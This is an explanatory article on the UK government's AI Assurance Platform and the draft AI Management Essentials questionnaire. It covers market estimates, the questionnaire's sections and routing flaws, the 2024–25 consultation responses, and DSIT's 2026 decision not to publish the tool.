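# The UK government's AI Assurance Platform and AI Management Essentials tool

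## What AI assurance is, and the platform announced in November 2024

The AI Assurance Platform is a UK government project to create a single online hub of guidance and tools that help organisations check whether their AI systems are trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced it on 6 November 2024. Its first new product was to be AI Management Essentials (AIME), a free questionnaire to help businesses assess how well they manage the AI they build or use. DSIT opened a public consultation on a draft of AIME the same day, but said in February 2026 that it would not publish the tool. Both the platform and AIME were motivated by officials' aim, held since 2021, for Britain to grow an industry of firms that test and audit AI, much like the one it has for cyber security.

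### Checking an AI system, and who does it

*Introduction to AI assurance* (DSIT, 2024) defines AI assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an auditor gives outsiders grounds to believe a company's figures.

Suppose a firm buys software that reads job applications and selects people to interview. The managers cannot see how it ranks applicants, and if it favours one group, they may turn away good candidates and break equality law without knowing it. To measure, the firm gathers data on the software, such as how often it passes applicants of different ages or ethnic backgrounds, along with any design documents the vendor can supply. To evaluate, it compares those results with a benchmark from a technical standard or a regulator's guidance and decides whether any gap is acceptable.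 It then has to communicate the result to the people who need it, who might include the head of recruitment, the applicants or a regulator.

DSIT works through a similar case, except that the firm built and trained the sifting tool itself. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the firm's staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures the outcomes. The results show that applicants from one particular area get through more often than others. Where people live can be linked to their ethnicity, age or disability, so the tool may be biased, and the auditor helps the developers correct it.

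This is a bias audit, one of several assurance techniques. DSIT's range runs from impact assessments, which rely on judgement about effects that nobody can yet observe, to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement. DSIT wants all of them to be based on agreed technical standards: "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

The vendor, the buyer or an independent auditor could check the recruitment software. The vendor knows the software best but also has the most to gain from a favourable result. The buyer bears the consequences of using it but may lack the skills to test it or access to the data behind it. The auditor has no stake in the sale but depends on the vendor and buyer for access. Only the auditor's work counts as third-party assurance, which means assurance by a body independent of both the system's developer and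 its user.

*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (extended version, 2021) makes the case for paying such an outsider. It was published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government unit that began this programme. The document distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People may trust a system that does not deserve it and come to harm, or refuse a good system and lose its benefits. For trust to match trustworthiness, somebody has to find out whether the system is sound and convey the evidence to people who cannot check it themselves. A vendor's own tests might establish this and still fail to convince the buyer, who cannot tell whether the vendor has reported them faithfully. CDEI concluded that checks by the developer or the customer would "in many cases" be insufficient. It also warned of "ethics washing", in which a company commissions only the checks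 that help its reputation.

### From CDEI to the platform

The government set up CDEI in 2018 to advise on the use of data and AI. In the short version of its December 2021 roadmap, CDEI hoped for a "thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem" within five years, with established professional services firms and start-ups selling assurance services. The model was the UK's cyber security industry, which CDEI said employed 43,000 people in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

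CDEI named six areas that needed work: demand for assurance, the supply of services, standards, a recognised profession, regulation and independent research. It judged that demand was limited and concentrated on risks to companies' reputations. Suppliers had little common understanding of what to check AI systems for or which standards to use.

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), then called CDEI, gathered views from industry in a December 2022 blog post, *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022). The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, a collection of examples from firms that assure AI in practice, came out in June 2023. CDEI took its new name in early 2024, as part of DSIT, and around then issued the *Introduction to AI assurance* and a Responsible AI Toolkit that gathered its guidance. Guidance for companies that buy AI for recruitment followed in March 2024. DSIT had therefore already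 published a fair amount of advice before it proposed a platform to hold it.

### What DSIT found in the market

DSIT announced the platform in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report on the state of the industry. The report drew on four pieces of commissioned research. The consultancy Frontier Economics produced an economic analysis. DG Cities, a research company, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 senior people in connected and autonomous vehicles, financial services, and recruitment. Thinks Insight & Strategy held focus groups with 35 members of the public, which were the basis of its *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*.

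Some of the work predates the Labour government that published it. A notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, records a £159,725 contract with Frontier Economics for research under the AI Assurance Programme from November 2023 to March 2024. The notice does not mention the market study, but the dates and the client are consistent with it.

Frontier estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK, together employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), the value of a sector's output minus the value of the inputs it uses up. DSIT reported that the UK market was larger relative to the size of the economy than those of the United States, Germany and France.

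Only 84 of the 524 firms, about one in six, had assurance as part of their core business, and they contributed £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion. The largest group was AI developers, with 225 firms. Another 182 were diversified firms that sold assurance among other services, and 33 were in-house adopters of AI. Charities, universities and research institutes were not counted because they do not sell commercial services.

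DSIT compared the 84 specialists with the 17 that a government study had identified in 2023, and inferred rapid growth. Part of the increase may come from differences in how the two studies searched for and classified firms. The minister's foreword to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the figure of 524 companies, while the introduction says the same 2024 research found "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". DSIT does not explain how the two figures relate.

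*AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), the write-up of DG Cities' research, reports a survey of customers in which 98% of respondents were familiar with risk assessment and 94% with performance testing and compliance audits. Fewer were familiar with bias audits (62%) and conformity assessment (61%), which checks that a product meets set requirements before sale. Familiarity was lowest for model cards (37%), which are short documents describing a model's purpose and limits, and red teaming (35%), in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Houghton and King observed that respondents knew best the terms tied to established processes. Companies assess risks and audit compliance in every part of their business, so the high figures don't necessarily show that respondents know how to assess an AI model.

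### Two forecasts for 2035

Headlines reported Frontier's estimate that the market could be worth £6.53 billion in 2035. That would require growth of a little over 18% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024.

DSIT gave more than one account of what the estimate depends on. In the foreword to its 2024 report, Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State, wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken". techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, likewise told its members that the growth would come if market barriers were addressed. But Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the consultancy's own summary, assumes that growth would continue at a rate similar to that of the last five years, "even if many of the current market barriers persist". The main text of DSIT's report gives the same account. On that reading, £6.53 billion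 is roughly the size the market would reach if little changed, and none of it measures the value of a platform or of any other government action.

Ten months later, DSIT gave a figure nearly three times as large, writing in its 2025 roadmap that the market could reach "over £18.8 billion" of GVA by 2035 if barriers to widespread AI adoption were addressed. Reaching that figure from the same base would take growth of a little over 30% a year. The condition is also much broader than Frontier's, since it concerns how fast the whole economy adopts AI, and DSIT set out no calculation for it in the roadmap. The ministerial statement of the same day, as reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), has "as much as £18.8 billion", which makes the figure a maximum rather than a minimum.

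The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the GVA of the entire British AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. The larger forecast therefore implies that within eleven years AI assurance alone will be larger than the whole AI sector was in 2024. This is not absurd, since the sector's GVA had doubled in a year and demand for assurance should rise with the use of AI, but the boom would have to last a long time. Analysts writing for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, were bolder, claiming that firms working on AI safety and reliability could unlock over £18 billion a year by 2030. None of these estimates is a safe basis for planning, because they put similar sums five years apart.

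### Weak demand, uncertain quality, muddled terms

DSIT thought the market was below its potential for three reasons, the first being weak demand. Only 44% of the business leaders surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with UK regulations. When Houghton and King asked why, about half cited a poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%), of assurance techniques (50%) or of assurance in general (48%). According to the economic analysis, most buyers of assurance mainly wanted to protect their reputations. CDEI had made the same complaint three years earlier.

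Britain also had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance, so customers could not easily tell a good audit from a poor one. DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum review in which about 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated metrics that could themselves lead to harm. Independent assessors struggled to get access to models. Developers have that access, which may be why they form the largest group of suppliers, but people in the focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer.

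British officials speak of "AI assurance", while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "AI risk management", and industries use their own terms. When Houghton and King asked business leaders which term they preferred for the process of making sure AI works as intended, 30% chose "AI governance" and 10% chose "AI assurance". A banker they interviewed called the government's term "too woolly". These responses are awkward for the department, which plans to put the term on the front of a website for small businesses.

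*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, supports at least part of the diagnosis. It found that a range of factors still limit both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them.

DSIT answered in November 2024 with four actions:

- an AI Assurance Platform, to raise demand;
- a "Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance", written with industry and promised by the end of 2024 (it appeared in September 2025);
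- joint work with the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, on research into new assurance techniques;
- a Terminology Tool for Responsible AI, to explain how British terms relate to those used elsewhere.

Frontier had identified a wider set of five policy areas, including incentives for firms to take up assurance, and accreditation schemes for assurance products and professionals. DSIT left accreditation to be considered in the roadmap. Its only statement on incentives was that it was looking to embed AIME in government procurement in the medium term, which would have given companies bidding for public contracts a reason to complete the questionnaire. Without such an incentive, the platform could only provide information, which helps a manager who does not know what a bias audit is more than one who knows but sees no reason to pay for it.

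### What the platform was to hold

DSIT described the platform as a "one-stop-shop" for developers and users of AI, especially start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which struggle to work out which frameworks, standards and legal requirements apply to them. Much of what it listed was already available elsewhere or did not yet exist.

| Resource | State on 6 November 2024 |
|---|---|
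| Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques | Available since June 2023 |
| Introduction to AI assurance | Available since February 2024 |
| AI Management Essentials (AIME) | Draft, open for consultation |
| AI Essentials toolkit | Planned, with AIME as its first tool |
| Terminology Tool for Responsible AI | In development |

The AI Essentials toolkit took its name and idea from Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification for basic cyber security. DSIT meant to condense the main governance frameworks and standards into simple tools for baseline good practice. The first tool, AIME, drew on the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and an international standard for managing AI.

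DSIT listed the terminology tool as a separate action and did not say that it would be part of the platform, though the two had similar purposes. DSIT had begun work on the tool with NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory. Businesses liked the idea when Houghton and King put it to them, but some worried that firms would treat any technique named in an official glossary as compulsory.

DSIT's documents differ on how much of the platform existed when it was announced. In the press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, DSIT wrote that the platform "brings together guidance and new practical resources" on such things as impact assessments and checking data for bias, and the present tense suggests a working service. In the report, DSIT wrote that it "is seeking to develop" a platform. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI assurance platform for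 enterprises* (2024) reported that the platform launched on 6 November, although it also noted that DSIT planned to develop new resources over time.

The report is a better guide than the press release because it sets out DSIT's commitments in detail. Even the press release uses the future tense a few paragraphs earlier, where it says that the key to the new support "will be a new AI assurance platform". According to the report, a small business looking for help that day could read the guidance DSIT had already issued and comment on a draft questionnaire.

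## The AI Management Essentials questionnaire

AIME was a form for assessing organisations. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) says the tool is meant to evaluate the processes behind AI products rather than the products themselves. A firm with badly biased recruitment software could therefore do well on the form if it kept good records, assessed its risks and dealt with complaints, although those habits should eventually expose the bias.

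Any organisation in any sector that developed, provided or used AI in its normal business could fill in the form. DSIT intended it mainly for SMEs and start-ups, and suggested that larger organisations assess one division or subsidiary at a time. It wanted someone who knew the organisation's governance well, such as a chief technology officer, to fill in the form, with help from an AI ethics officer or HR manager if the organisation had one.

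The tool was to be voluntary, and DSIT offered no certificate for completing it. Completing it did not amount to compliance with any law or standard, though DSIT said a firm would become "better positioned for a foundational level of compliance" with the documents on which it had based the questions.

### Three sources, three pilots

DSIT began with a literature review of AI governance frameworks and chose three: the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI Act. Officials used thematic analysis to find ideas that recurred across the three documents, then turned those ideas into questions. Over the following months, they ran three pilots of a prototype with industry organisations. They then held three workshops with regulators and policy makers, government departments, and SMEs that techUK brought in. The consultation papers did not name the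 pilot organisations or report the pilot results, so respondents could not tell which questions had already caused problems.

DSIT also did not say which question came from which source, but the wording often suggests it. The clearest source is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology - Artificial intelligence - Management system* (2023), which sets requirements for an AI management system in an organisation of any size. An organisation must design its risk assessments so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", then compare the results with its own risk criteria and prioritise the risks for treatment. Questions 5.2.1 to 5.2.3 of AIME cover the same three points in the same order. DSIT dropped the word "repeated", which makes the first question harder to answer, because a firm that has assessed a system only once has no earlier results to compare.

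Question 4.1, on impact assessment, follows the standard nearly as closely. DSIT used almost the same list of effects that the standard says organisations should consider. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides et al., 2024) summarises the standard's list as effects on people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, universal human rights, and societies.

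NIST's framework is voluntary guidance with four functions: govern (build a culture of risk management), map (identify risks in context), measure (assess and track them) and manage (prioritise them and act). NIST's item-by-item mapping of the framework to ISO/IEC 42001 includes an inventory of AI systems, policies on third-party risks, and monitoring of systems in use, all of which also appear in AIME. Many of NIST's items have several counterparts in the ISO standard, which helps explain how DSIT could condense its sources into one short form and why nobody can trace every question to just one of them.

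The EU AI Act is a law that divides uses of AI into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and puts extensive duties on the high-risk ones. Its articles on risk management, data governance and technical documentation correspond roughly to sections 5, 6 and 10 of AIME. Its article on human oversight has no counterpart, because none of DSIT's questions is about whether a person reviews a system's output or can overrule it. DSIT did not adopt the Act's risk levels, so outside the fairness section, a firm that uses AI to sort invoices would face much the same questions as one that uses it to sort patients.

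### The Cyber Essentials model

The Cyber Essentials standard requires five technical controls, which the security company Logiq lists as firewalls, secure configuration, security update management, user access control and malware protection.

Cyber Essentials has two levels, according to *Cyber security for business*, a guide from the Northern Irish advice service nibusinessinfo. For the basic level, a business completes a questionnaire on the five controls and a qualified assessor reviews the answers. Prices start at £320 plus VAT, and the certificate lasts 12 months. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also carries out a technical audit of the firm's IT systems. On its *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, the government reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference may be because firms that adopt the controls are more careful anyway.

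Some readers would see a parallel between AIME and Cyber Essentials, Smith and Whittaker suggested in *UK AI Management Essentials Tool published and public consultation open*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon. The parallel is looser than the names imply, since AIME, unlike Cyber Essentials, had no assessor, certificate or second level. AIME is closer to the free online readiness tool that gives businesses a tailored action plan before they apply for a Cyber Essentials certificate, which is described in *Protect your business from online threats with Cyber Essentials* (2026). DSIT planned to turn AIME into an interactive decision tree "loosely based" on that tool, according to its *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool: government response* (2026).

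The subject matter differs too. An assessor can fairly easily establish whether a laptop has malware protection, but whether a company has a "clear" definition of fairness is much more a matter of opinion.

### The ten sections

DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), the consultation draft PDF, contains 54 tick-box questions, or 49 if the sub-parts of a question count as one. The web version, *AI Management Essentials tool*, has an extra part on universal human rights in question 4.1, which brings the 54 to 55. In the PDF, 29 of the 54 are plain yes/no questions. Most of the others ask about the firm's AI systems and offer "Yes, for all", "Yes, for some" and "Not for any". Every section opens with a statement of good practice, such as "We have a clear, accessible and suitable AI policy for our organisation."

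Sections 1 to 3 make up the first theme, internal processes. Section 1 is about the AI system record, an inventory of the firm's AI systems and their documentation, which DSIT says can be as simple as files on a shared drive. A firm with a record then states how many of its systems the record covers ("All", "The majority" or "Some"), whether it has a process for adding new systems, and whether it gets documentation from suppliers. Section 2 takes the same approach to the AI policy. The firm states whether all employees can read the policy, whether it helps them judge if AI suits a given task, and whether it assigns responsibilities. The last question in each section is how often the firm reviews the record or policy.

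Section 3, on fairness, applies only to firms with AI systems that "directly impact individuals". DSIT's explanatory note defines this category broadly to include systems that make decisions about people, systems that process personal or protected characteristics, and systems such as chatbots where the person affected is also the user. The remaining questions cover definitions of fairness, ways to detect unfair outcomes, and monitoring over time. DSIT described fairness only as a broad principle found in many areas of law, so each firm would assess itself against its own definition.

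The second theme, managing risks, takes up sections 4 to 8 and more than half of the questions. Section 4, on impact assessment, covers a system's possible effects on people, society and the environment. Section 5, on risk assessment, is the longest, and the risks it covers include harm to the firm's own reputation. Besides the three questions that resemble the ISO standard, the section covers monitoring for errors, repairing failures, and whether the firm has decided in advance what would make it stop using a system.

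Section 6, on data management, is mostly for firms that train or fine-tune AI themselves. They report whether they document where their data came from and how they prepared it, and whether the data is complete, representative and of adequate quality. Section 7 covers bias. DSIT kept bias separate from fairness because it saw bias as a statistical feature of a process, and unfairness as the result of using a biased process in the real world.

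Section 8, on data protection, is based more on existing British law than on the three frameworks. Its questions include whether the firm records personal data breaches and whether it carries out data protection impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data. The law already requires both. A firm that answers "No" to either could therefore be breaking the law, whereas a "No" in section 2 would mean only that the firm lacked a policy.

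Communication, the last theme, has two sections. Section 9 covers how employees, users and outsiders can report problems, and how the firm responds. DSIT suggested 72 hours as a rule of thumb for a timely response, borrowing the deadline for reporting data breaches. Question 9.2 is whether people who report a concern have "options for either anonymity or confidentiality or both". ISO/IEC 42001 also provides for confidential and anonymous reporting by staff, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Section 10 covers documents for third parties, which may be technical, such as manuals and model cards, or non-technical, such as impact assessments.

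### Skip rules and missing parts

Few firms would have answered all 54 questions, because DSIT marked some answers with an instruction to skip ahead. The skipped questions usually made sense only after a "yes". For example, a firm with no AI policy goes straight from 2.1 to section 3. The table gives the number of questions in each section of the PDF and the fewest a firm could answer by following the instructions.

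| Section | Questions | Fewest a firm could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI system record | 5 | 1 |
| 2. AI policy | 5 | 1 |
| 3. Fairness | 5 | 1 |
| 4. Impact assessment | 5 | 3 |
| 5. Risk assessment | 9 | 5 |
| 6. Data management | 6 | 2 |
| 7. Bias mitigation | 4 | 3 |
| 8. Data protection | 5 | 4 |
| 9. Issue reporting | 6 | 4 |
| 10. Third party communication | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 54 | 26 |

The firms that take the shortest route through the questionnaire are mostly those with the fewest AI management practices in place. This is convenient for them, but it means they see fewer of the practices DSIT wanted them to learn about.

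Some of the questionnaire's routing is faulty. At 5.1, a firm that assesses the risks of all or some of its systems is told to continue to 5.1. DSIT presumably meant 5.2.1. A person with a printed form would work that out, but a decision tree built on the same instructions would loop. The mistake is still in the web version, which DSIT last updated in February 2026. In section 9, a firm with no way for people to report concerns skips to 9.4, where it has to say whether its reporting procedures are transparent.

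The tool was planned in three parts: the questionnaire, a rating for each section calculated from the answers, and a list of recommended actions. DSIT intended to develop the ratings and recommendations after the consultation but then decided not to publish the tool, so the public saw only the questions.

A rating would have needed a rule for skipped questions. A firm can skip the rest of section 3 either because it has no AI that affects individuals or because it has such AI but no definition of fairness. Both firms would leave the same questions blank, but only the second has a serious gap. DSIT is not alone in facing this kind of problem, and *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) includes scoring guidelines with its questionnaire, which is based on the NIST framework.

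### A recruitment firm fills in the form

Suppose a recruitment firm with 30 staff uses one AI system, a CV screener that it buys as an online service.

The firm does reasonably well in section 1. The office manager keeps a folder with the contract and the user guide, so the firm answers "Yes" at 1.1 and "All" at 1.2. It has no process for adding new systems, so it answers "No" at 1.3. Question 1.4, on getting documentation from suppliers, is hard to answer because the vendor sent a user guide but would not describe its training data. The choices are "Yes, always", "Yes, sometimes" and "No", which cover how often the firm gets documents but not how much they contain. The firm settles for "Yes, sometimes". It looks through the folder when the contract comes up for renewal, so it answers "Once a year" at 1.5.

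The screener affects individuals, so section 3 applies. The directors have agreed in writing that it should pass men and women at similar rates, which justifies "Yes, for all" at 3.2. Nobody has compared the rates, however, so the answers on detecting unfairness (3.3) and monitoring it (3.4) are both "Not for any". The firm must still answer 3.5, on how often it reviews these processes, although it has none. The lowest option is "Less than once a year".

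In Section 6, the firm answers "No" at 6.1 because it does not train AI, and skips to 6.6, which covers written contracts with third parties that process personal data. It has one with the vendor, so it ticks "Yes, always". This is its only answer about how it manages data, and it is the best one available, even though the firm does not know what data was used to build the screener.

That ignorance affects the firm's answers in section 7. It does nothing about bias in the training data, so it answers "Not for any" to 7.1. In 7.2, a firm that buys in AI reports whether it has "records of the full extent of the data" used to train it. This firm has none, so it ticks "Not for any" and follows the instruction to skip to 7.4, which covers processes for complying with rules about bias. It has no such processes and answers "No".

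The question the recruitment firm skipped, 7.3, is whether it carries out due diligence on the training data to guard against harmful bias. The rule has some logic, since a buyer cannot inspect data it has never seen. But DSIT's note on 7.3 gives a different example of due diligence, which is to request and review the results of the vendor's bias audits. The firm could request these by email. Under the rule, buyers without data records don't see this suggestion, though they have the most use for it. DSIT did not write a recommended action triggered by the answer at 7.2, which might have filled the gap.

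### Answers that nobody checks

The exercise would still have helped this firm. Its directors would have learned that they have a fairness target but no figures to measure it, and that the next AI tool the firm buys may never be recorded in the office manager's folder. They could repeat the form a year later to see what had changed. Nobody has much reason to lie on it as long as the answers stay inside the firm.

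A client who wanted to know whether the firm's screening was fair would learn much less from the completed form, because DSIT did not require evidence for the answers and nobody was to check them. Even honest answers are hard to compare. One firm might answer "Yes" at 5.2.1 because it has tested its method of risk assessment, and another because it has a spreadsheet that looks sensible. The Local Government Association, in *DSIT Consultation*, objected to the yes/no format, and other respondents wanted some form of audit if government buyers were going to rely on the results. There was also no published scoring rule, so a firm could not quote a rating that meant the same thing to everyone. Under Cyber Essentials, a buyer at least knows that a qualified assessor has read the answers, for which the supplier pays from a few hundred pounds a year.

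## The consultation and the decision not to publish the tool, 2024–2026

DSIT consulted on the draft of AIME from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025. Anyone could reply, through an online survey or by email, though officials particularly wanted to hear from start-ups and SMEs. All 16 questions were optional. DSIT's published response covers the last eleven, which deal with the tool's structure, its content and its possible use in government buying.

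DSIT analysed 65 responses, 61 from the survey and four by email. They came from businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, academics and legal services. DSIT did not publish how many came from each group, including the SMEs the tool was meant for.

The respondents also volunteered, so they probably already thought AI governance was worth some effort. Owners of small firms who didn't think so would rarely have heard of the consultation. DSIT reports its results as "most" or "the vast majority" without counts, so an objection from "some" respondents might have come from three people or twenty. A single response could also represent many people. The law firm Cripps, for example, assembled 49 participants, about half of them qualified lawyers, and split them into four groups to write one submission.

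Several organisations published their submissions, which set out the arguments in far more detail than DSIT's summary. However, these submissions come mostly from professional bodies and policy specialists.

### Approval, and doubts about who could use it

According to DSIT, the vast majority of respondents thought AIME was a valuable initiative. The published submissions support this. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025), a data policy think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, found the tool practical and well structured. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, thought it clear and easy to understand (*Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*). BCS, the professional body for IT, consulted six of its specialists, who saw a useful start for organisations not yet ready for full ISO certification but feared that small firms would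 find it bureaucratic (Penketh, 2025, *BCS' Response*).

The best evidence on whether businesses would want to fill in the tool, rather than just like the idea of it, is *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025) by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), which had SMEs try the draft. A couple of them realised that they ought to have an AI policy, which is the effect DSIT hoped for. But the SMEs were not convinced that the benefits would justify the effort, and some thought a business daunted by the tool might decide against using AI. ICAEW does not report how many firms took part. It also has an interest in the matter, since it suggested that chartered accountants could advise SMEs on completing the form.

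ICAEW mainly argued that DSIT had written for technology companies, whereas most SMEs buy AI rather than build it. The draft defined "AI systems" but not AI, and small firms often don't know that a product they use contains AI. Few small businesses have a chief technology officer or an AI ethics officer to fill in the form. Penketh records that Gill Ringland, one of the BCS specialists, said the chief executive in many SMEs also handles technology and personnel and would give the form low priority. Luke Farley, another BCS specialist, thought the tool's name would mislead people, who would expect to learn how to manage AI but would find a compliance list.

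DSIT accepted most of this. It promised plainer terminology in future guidance and said it would explore templates and online tools to go with it.

An overwhelming majority of respondents supported turning the questionnaire into an interactive decision tree, which would show each user only the relevant questions. All participants in Cripps' *Part one* preferred this format. CIPL wanted DSIT to keep a complete printable version as well, and to add a box after each question for firms to explain their answers. A good format alone would not have attracted users, however. ICAEW cited a government survey in which only about a tenth of organisations had heard of Cyber Essentials, ten years after its launch.

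### One form for every kind of user

The most common complaint was that every organisation got the same form. A start-up that trains its own models has little in common with a shop that uses a chatbot, and respondents asked for separate routes according to an organisation's size and role. Cripps' participants agreed "almost unanimously" that the tool should begin by establishing what kind of organisation was answering and what AI it used. One participant quoted in Cripps' *Part two* thought DSIT's tool was "too burdensome for beginners and too basic for developers". ICAEW similarly proposed a technical version for developers and a simpler one for users, plus "not applicable" and "I don't know" as possible answers.

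Other respondents disagreed about which companies the tool should cover. CIPL wanted DSIT to aim it at SMEs, because larger companies already have policies that go further. In a joint response, the Local Government Association and three other local government bodies, including Socitm, which represents digital leaders in public services, wanted large suppliers included. Councils buy much of their software from a few big vendors and struggle to get information out of them, so a tool for small suppliers would miss the companies that worry councils most. DSIT later chose to concentrate on SMEs and did not answer the councils' point about large vendors.

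Buyers who cannot see inside a vendor's system were a related problem. CIPL thought few firms could answer yes to question 7.2, on records of a bought-in system's training data, and suggested replacing it with one on whether they had reviewed whatever documentation the vendor did provide. It made an exception for the makers of large language models, who in its view generally publish such documents. Responsible AI UK (2025), a publicly funded network of researchers, reported the opposite from members who build AI tools for law enforcement. They found that secrecy about the training data of these models was preventing developers from showing that their own products were unbiased. (The network dated its submission 3 February 2025, five days after the deadline, and DSIT has not said whether it counted late responses.)

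ICAEW proposed a more ambitious remedy, in which vendors would give customers their own completed AIME questionnaires or an independent assessor's report. That would have saved each customer from investigating the same product and created some work for the assurance industry DSIT wants to grow. DSIT listed the difficulty of assessing bought-in systems among its findings but proposed nothing to make vendors disclose more.

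Respondents also wanted topics added. DSIT reports requests for more on monitoring AI systems after deployment, on staff skills and training, and on ethics. The submissions contain others that DSIT left out of its summary:

- CIPL and some of Cripps' participants raised the omission of human oversight.
- All of Cripps' participants wanted a question on intellectual property.
- Responsible AI UK wanted a section on who is accountable when an AI system goes wrong.

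DSIT replied that it would consider further technical guidance on monitoring. It refused a request to link the tool explicitly to legislation and standards, saying that these change too often. The refusal is a little odd, since the questionnaire itself drew on two frameworks and a law, and Responsible AI UK's researchers had welcomed the draft's references to British data protection rules. However, ICAEW had already found a broken link to official guidance in the draft.

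The requests were hard to satisfy together because respondents wanted the form to be simpler for small firms and also to cover more topics. Separate routes are the obvious way to do both, which may be why so many people suggested them.

### Making government suppliers complete it

DSIT saw AIME as a procurement measure before it published the draft. In an early 2024 update on government procurement, DSIT and the Crown Commercial Service, the central purchasing body, listed AIME among their actions to ensure good practice and expected to launch it that year. The consultation's fuller version of the idea would have required companies supplying the government with AI products and services to complete AIME to demonstrate a baseline of responsible management. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Feryal Clark (2024) called government procurement "a powerful lever" that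 could drive demand for assurance.

The overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that this would be a strong incentive, which the tool badly needed. A participant who ran an SME told Cripps that Cyber Essentials at least gives a business a certificate to show others, and without that, "why would I bother with it?" The Local Government Association expected voluntary use to be patchy and wanted AIME made mandatory across public sector procurement.

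Most respondents also acknowledged that the requirement could harm competition by burdening small suppliers. The published submissions were more divided.

| Submission | Would it harm competition? | What the respondent wanted |
|---|---|---|
| ICAEW | Yes, small firms would lose work to bigger ones | Affordable advice for SMEs; perhaps certification |
| Cripps | It might, through cost and delay | An audit trail; demands that match the risk |
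| CIPL | It might, but DSIT could limit the harm | Lighter demands for low-risk AI; acceptance of other certificates |
| Penketh, for BCS | Members disagreed | Buyers with the skill to judge the answers |
| Responsible AI UK | No | Alignment with accountability tools made for the police |
| Local Government Association | No, AIME could help SMEs enter the market | A mandatory tool, with outside verification for high-risk uses |

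Responsible AI UK expected no harm because much of AIME overlapped with data protection duties that firms already have. Some sections do overlap, but that does not help a small supplier with the unfamiliar ones, such as the impact of AI on society and the environment. Steve Sands of BCS argued more convincingly in Penketh's document that forcing suppliers to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 would be much more onerous. Ringland answered, in effect, that large companies could point to international standards they already met while small ones did the extra work. CIPL's proposal to accept other certificates in place of AIME would probably have widened the gap between them.

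The requirement would also have given firms a reason to answer falsely, because favourable answers could help them win a contract. ICAEW pointed out that businesses could "simply respond 'yes' to all the questions". Even truthful answers might rank suppliers wrongly. Cripps gave the example of a firm that takes a single step against bias in its few AI systems and answers "Yes, for all", while a firm with a whole suite of measures covering most of its systems can answer only "Yes, for some". The second firm would presumably get the lower rating despite doing more to address bias.

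The Local Government Association suggested that public buying organisations coordinate the audits respondents wanted, so that councils could share the country's limited supply of auditors. If suppliers had to pay for them, however, the audits would add to the burden on SMEs. The most sensible compromise was to vary the requirement, either by company size or contract value, as respondents suggested, or by risk, as CIPL suggested. The participants in Cripps' *Part three* liked the principle but had little faith in it, because in their experience of government contracts "tailored approaches were unheard of".

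A rule about tenders would also have missed a lot of AI. The Local Government Association noted that suppliers increasingly add AI to software councils already use, often without any new procurement.

DSIT did not choose between these options. It wrote that the feedback would inform future policy, and that it no longer needed to decide on a requirement because there would be no tool.

### The decision

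DSIT's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) is dated December on its cover, but the department did not post it until 6 February 2026, just over a year after the consultation closed. By then it had published its roadmap for third-party assurance. On the original consultation page, *AI Management Essentials tool*, DSIT had told respondents that it would use their feedback to "further refine" AIME.

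The decision is easy to miss because DSIT states that it "will not be publishing AIME" near the end of the document, in its reply to the questions on procurement. In the executive summary, DSIT writes only that it plans to "refine our approach" and develop guidance for SMEs on the basic governance needed to deploy AI responsibly. By the last paragraph, the commitment to new guidance has weakened from a plan to "any work we undertake".

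Some respondents had expected the tool to be widely used. In their foreword to Cripps' 12,000-word submission, Kenyon and Holman (2025) predicted that every business in the country "will soon encounter AIME (or a version of it)".

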